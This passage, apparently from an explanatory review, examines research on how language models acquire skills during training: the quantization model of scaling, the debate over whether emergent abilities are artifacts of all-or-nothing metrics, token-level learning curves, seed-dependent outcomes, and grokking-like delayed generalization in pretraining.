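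With the simplest optimizer, a skill that appears a tenth as often as another moves the weights a tenth as much. Michaud's team, like most developers, used Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. While the more frequent skill produces large gradients, it mostly determines the direction of each step. Once the network has learned that skill, Adam scales up the weak gradients from the rarer one.

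In the extreme case, skills are learned one after another, each taking the same time, and the step exponent rises to α, equal to the parameter exponent. When Ziming Liu's team trained networks on multitask sparse parity with different Adam settings, the step exponents from the best settings tended to fall between α/(α+1) and α. The step exponent therefore depends on both skill frequencies and the training method, which the original theory leaves out.

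The assumption that each quantum needs its own share of parameters is also doubtful. Ziming Liu's team simulated networks with more skills than parameters, so the skills had to overlap. Loss fell faster with size than the quantization model predicts. If use frequency falls as 1/k, α is zero and the quantization model predicts a parameter exponent of zero, but the simulation gave 0.34. That happens to match the Chinchilla exponent, but a simulation with 1,000 artificial skills is weak evidence about language. In similar simulations, some skills also got worse as the network learned others, which cannot happen if learning only adds quanta.

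### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model treats quanta as independent, so the order in which a network learns them depends only on how often each is used. Another experiment by Ziming Liu's team shows how the independence assumption can fail. They trained a network on three equally frequent tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. The network began to learn the third task only after it had mastered the other two. When the team replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn the new task, so it had evidently been building the original third skill out of the two easier ones.

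The effect can determine whether a network learns a skill at all. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used four basic tasks, each the parity of a different set of 4 bits out of 64, and a composite task, the parity of all 16 of those bits. Of 40 networks trained on the basic and composite tasks together, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it, although they saw at least as many examples of it.

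A likely explanation is that the first layer computes the four basic answers and the second layer combines them, so the network never has to find 16 relevant bits at once. Consistent with this, networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly than those with two.

The 2023 paper suggested that developers might predict when a model will gain an ability by estimating how often that ability would help with the training text. That estimate would have been misleading in the 2025 experiment. Networks trained only on the composite task needed the ability on every example and still failed to learn it, while those that needed it on a fifth of their examples usually succeeded. Michaud and his coauthors call their task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train specialized models in many fields without broad data. Self-driving cars, for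 instance, do not have to learn from general text.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for skills that depend on one another in real language models. Of the 91 small tasks they wrote, 53 were simple, such as converting a word to uppercase or naming a country's capital, and 38 combined simple operations, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They gave the tasks to saved snapshots of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy.

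The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even though some of the models had trained on very different mixtures of text. The models learned copying first, then changing letters to capitals, then changing the forms of words, and later translation. Multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning were among the last. The quantization model predicts a shared order if the use frequencies are similar in different collections of text, but a shared order would also appear if some tasks are harder than others for any model.

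The evidence for dependence is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 it emerged before both. Those three all involved picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, while the composite versions used single words, so the simple version may have been harder. The 54 cases also include ties, which are easy to get with only about 20 snapshots of each model.

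The shared order also depends on how emergence is defined. When Emmy Liu's team instead defined it as the point where a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They argue that a fixed threshold is better because a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task.

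The team also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. They recorded a model's internal activity while it did each task correctly, then estimated the composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average when other composite tasks were available for comparison, and by about 24 when only simple ones were. Knowing when a model learns the simple tasks is therefore not enough to predict when it will learn to combine them.

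## Do language models learn in jumps, or do the measurements create them?

Most reports of emergent abilities rely on scores such as accuracy, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that these scores can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If that is right, some of the jumps that the quantization model is meant to explain may be artifacts of the scoring.

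### How a score can create a jump

Suppose the answer to a question is five tokens long, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. To get credit, it needs all five:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

When a model's accuracy on each token improves from 10% to 50%, its accuracy on whole five-token answers rises only from 0.001% to 3%. In general, a model with loss ℓ on each token gets an answer of L tokens right with probability e^(−Lℓ). Whole-answer accuracy therefore stays near zero while the loss falls smoothly, then climbs once Lℓ is small.

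Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. When a model's probability for the right answer to a two-way question rises from 45% to 55%, its score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When the team rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. The tests were also too short, which made the smaller models look worse than they were. A model with a 30% chance of getting each of five tokens right answers about one question in 400 correctly, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. With more questions, every model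 in the family scored above chance.

The team then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics (multiple-choice grade and exact string match) accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand. On tasks where the performance of Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

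Schaeffer's team also created jumps deliberately by changing the measurement. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

### What the critique leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, but say that others might be real. Their arithmetic test used four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it could not rule out an abrupt change somewhere in the 26-fold range between the two largest.

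A smooth change can also be surprisingly fast. By Schaeffer's formula, GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition between two model sizes means that the loss on the answer fell about elevenfold, from 2.5 to 0.22. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, the average loss on text would have fallen by less than a fifth between the same two models. The calculation is rough, since it treats tokens as independent and ignores the extra sharpness from always choosing the top-ranked token. But it suggests that addition improved far faster than the models' predictions in general, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why.

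Other researchers found bends in performance curves that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

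The survey also questions the formula Schaeffer's team used to look for emergence in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the total improvement by the typical step between models, so four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the team's threshold, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

A bend in a continuous measure is weaker evidence of a jump in learning than a discontinuity would be, but it contradicts the idea that continuous measures always improve steadily. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports something closer to a discontinuity, with several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changing abruptly at the same time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

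### Could any result refute the quantization model?

The critique is awkward for the quantization model, in which a network either has a skill or lacks it. If the probability of the right answer rises gradually, it is unclear what the network learned all at once. Eric Michaud, the model's lead author, replied in January 2026 that several quanta can each shift the probabilities before accuracy changes. For example, three quanta might raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, then 35%, then 55%. If the leading wrong answer stays at 40%, accuracy changes only when the network learns the third quantum.

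Michaud worries that this reply adds "epicycles", the extra circles ancient astronomers used to make their model of the planets match observations. The worry is justified as long as loss curves are the only evidence, because none could prove the quantization model wrong.

Researchers could test the quantization model in two ways. If the model is right, the separate changes inside a network that produce a gradual curve should each be sharp. And if researchers train many networks of the same size, each should clearly have a given skill or clearly lack it. Finding networks at every level in between would count against the model, at least for a skill that nobody can divide further. Researchers would have to decide how many quanta a task involves before seeing the results, because otherwise a defender of the model could always add another to explain them.

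### When models learn each token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens on a much larger scale than Michaud's 2023 study. They carried out over 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. For each token in a held-out sample, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss:

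loss at time t ≈ final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The learning time τ is when the loss has completed half its drop, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. The loss takes about 4.4/λ to go from 10% to 90% of the drop.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the shape or the timing of these drops determines the form of the average loss curve. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced every token's drop with the same average shape, centered on that token's learning time. The sum closely matched the rate at which the real average loss fell. The model learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, and the learning times roughly followed a power law. They got the same result when they varied the amount of data (50 runs) or the size of the model (60 runs) and replaced time in the formula with data or size.

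Researchers also changed the distribution of difficulty directly, using arithmetic problems of ten difficulty levels. When all levels were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. This is good evidence that the mix of easy and hard material shapes the loss curve.

If tokens are learned in a roughly fixed order, that order should be similar across training runs. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss on the same token dropped at similar times, though the team shows this only for representative tokens. In the arithmetic experiment, two networks trained on different mixtures of easy and hard problems learned 5,955 shared test problems in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87.

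In ordinary text, the model learned common tokens before rare ones, as expected under the quantization model. But it also learned tokens that depend on a few words of context before those that depend on a long stretch of it, so difficulty may matter as well as frequency.

Wang's results support the idea that a smooth average hides many events at different times. They are much weaker evidence that each event is a jump, because an S-curve with a small λ is a long, gentle slope. The team reports how well the reconstruction matches the average, with an R² of 0.955 to 0.988 in tests on small models, but not what share of individual tokens the curve fits well. Errors on single tokens can cancel out in an average. The team acknowledges that the resources the method requires limited how many settings and model families they could cover.

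One token can depend on several quanta, so the two are not equivalent. Wang and colleagues assume, in a theoretical appendix, that a token becomes easy to predict only once the model has learned every regularity it depends on. Michaud's reply implies that each quantum can lower the loss by itself. Fitting one S-curve per token cannot show which view is right, because the fit picks out the largest drop and smooths over any smaller ones.

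### Looking for jumps beneath a smooth curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills involved in predicting a single token. They split the movement of the network's weights during training into the directions along which the loss surface curves most steeply. They then estimated how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction, and grouped tokens whose loss changed in the same way at the same time.

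They first tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position, such as hundreds or tens. It did not pick out the digits that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. When they split the loss by direction, these digits made up 97% of one group, so learning to carry had left a distinct trace that was not visible in the total loss.

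The researchers did the same with a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The loss on these groups changed suddenly along some directions, while their total loss stayed smooth.

This is the right kind of evidence for testing the quantization model, because it comes from the components of the total loss curve. But Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. They count hidden breakthroughs in 36% of the groups in the arithmetic experiment, compared with none for ordinary loss. That count measures how many groups changed fastest after the total loss had flattened, and is weak evidence of how sharp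 the changes were. They also left out tokens whose loss rose along a given direction, which removed nearly half the tokens on average. They acknowledge that one direction may mix several concepts and that the method would take a lot of compute on large models.

### Same size, different outcomes

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the team tested them on 40-digit numbers.

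The smallest networks all failed the test. Once networks had at least three layers (or, in separate experiments, two attention heads per layer), they split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that did well grew gradually as size increased further.

Training only one network at each size can make this gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 23% chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, and might conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With other seeds, the same experiment could show steady progress or even a decline.

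Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure. The networks still fell into two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split.

To avoid the cost of training larger models from scratch many times, the team started with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on a mix of news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at 25% or more. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all reached about 25% or more. The losses on MMLU answers also split into groups, while the losses on the training data formed a smooth distribution with a single peak.

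MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The groups of models differed mainly in whether they had relearned to answer in the required format, which is a much simpler skill than knowing the answers. This might also help explain why the curves for continuous measures on MMLU change slope at a certain point in pretraining.

In a third experiment, the team trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most six-layer networks applied the correct rule to new sentences every time, while some never did. But three-layer networks' scores clustered around 70%, so a network can also end up applying a rule inconsistently.

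Zhao's results fit the idea that a network either has a skill or lacks it. They also challenge both sides of the earlier debate, because the split between networks with and without a skill remained under continuous measures, and the size at which an ability appeared depended partly on luck. The role of luck is also a problem for the quantization model, according to which larger networks learn more skills from one shared list, in the same order. It does not necessarily conflict with the similar learning times that Wang's team found, because Wang measured ordinary text prediction, while Zhao mostly tested problems unlike the training examples. Like the comparisons of GPT-3 models, Zhao's experiments cannot show whether any one network acquired its skill suddenly.

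### Known circuits and grokking in pretraining

The best-known example of a circuit forming abruptly in language models is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in a text. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite it as a case where a sudden drop in loss revealed a new mechanism. Scoring by accuracy cannot have created this jump, because it was seen in the loss, which is continuous. Induction heads are unusually easy to notice, though, because repetition is so common in text.

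Grokking is harder to identify in pretraining because a language model usually trains on each text about once, so it has no long period of training on data it has already memorized. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for an equivalent in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions on math, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

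Performance on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had leveled off. The delay differed between groups and tended to be longer for texts the model memorized later. Li and colleagues call this "local" grokking because the model does not start to generalize at a single moment.

They also looked for an internal change during the delay. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, the model increasingly sent different texts through similar sequences of experts. This similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value across the four subjects, whereas training loss did not track accuracy reliably. But the team had only ten snapshots of the model, and two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if neither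 causes the other.

Li and colleagues' choice of questions weakens the evidence for sudden generalization. They focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly on a consistent basis, and grouped them by when that began, so accuracy in each group was bound to rise around that time. Memorization also has an unusual meaning here, since a model can have a low loss on a text it has not yet seen. The study provides reasonable evidence that benchmark performance can improve after loss has leveled off, but the resemblance to grokking in small networks is loose.

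*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled test, with pairs of sentences that isolate a single point of grammar. Instead of the usual split between training and test data, it accounted for what the model had been exposed to during pretraining. It found delayed generalization for five grammatical phenomena. After the delay, the model's internal representations also better predicted whether a sentence was grammatical.

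These studies of learning over time all concern pretraining or similar training on fixed examples. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Skills may develop differently there. If the reward is all-or-nothing, training uses the kind of score that Schaeffer's team criticized. A model that gets 3% of its answers completely right then has far fewer rewards to learn from than one that gets 33% right, even if its individual steps are only somewhat worse.
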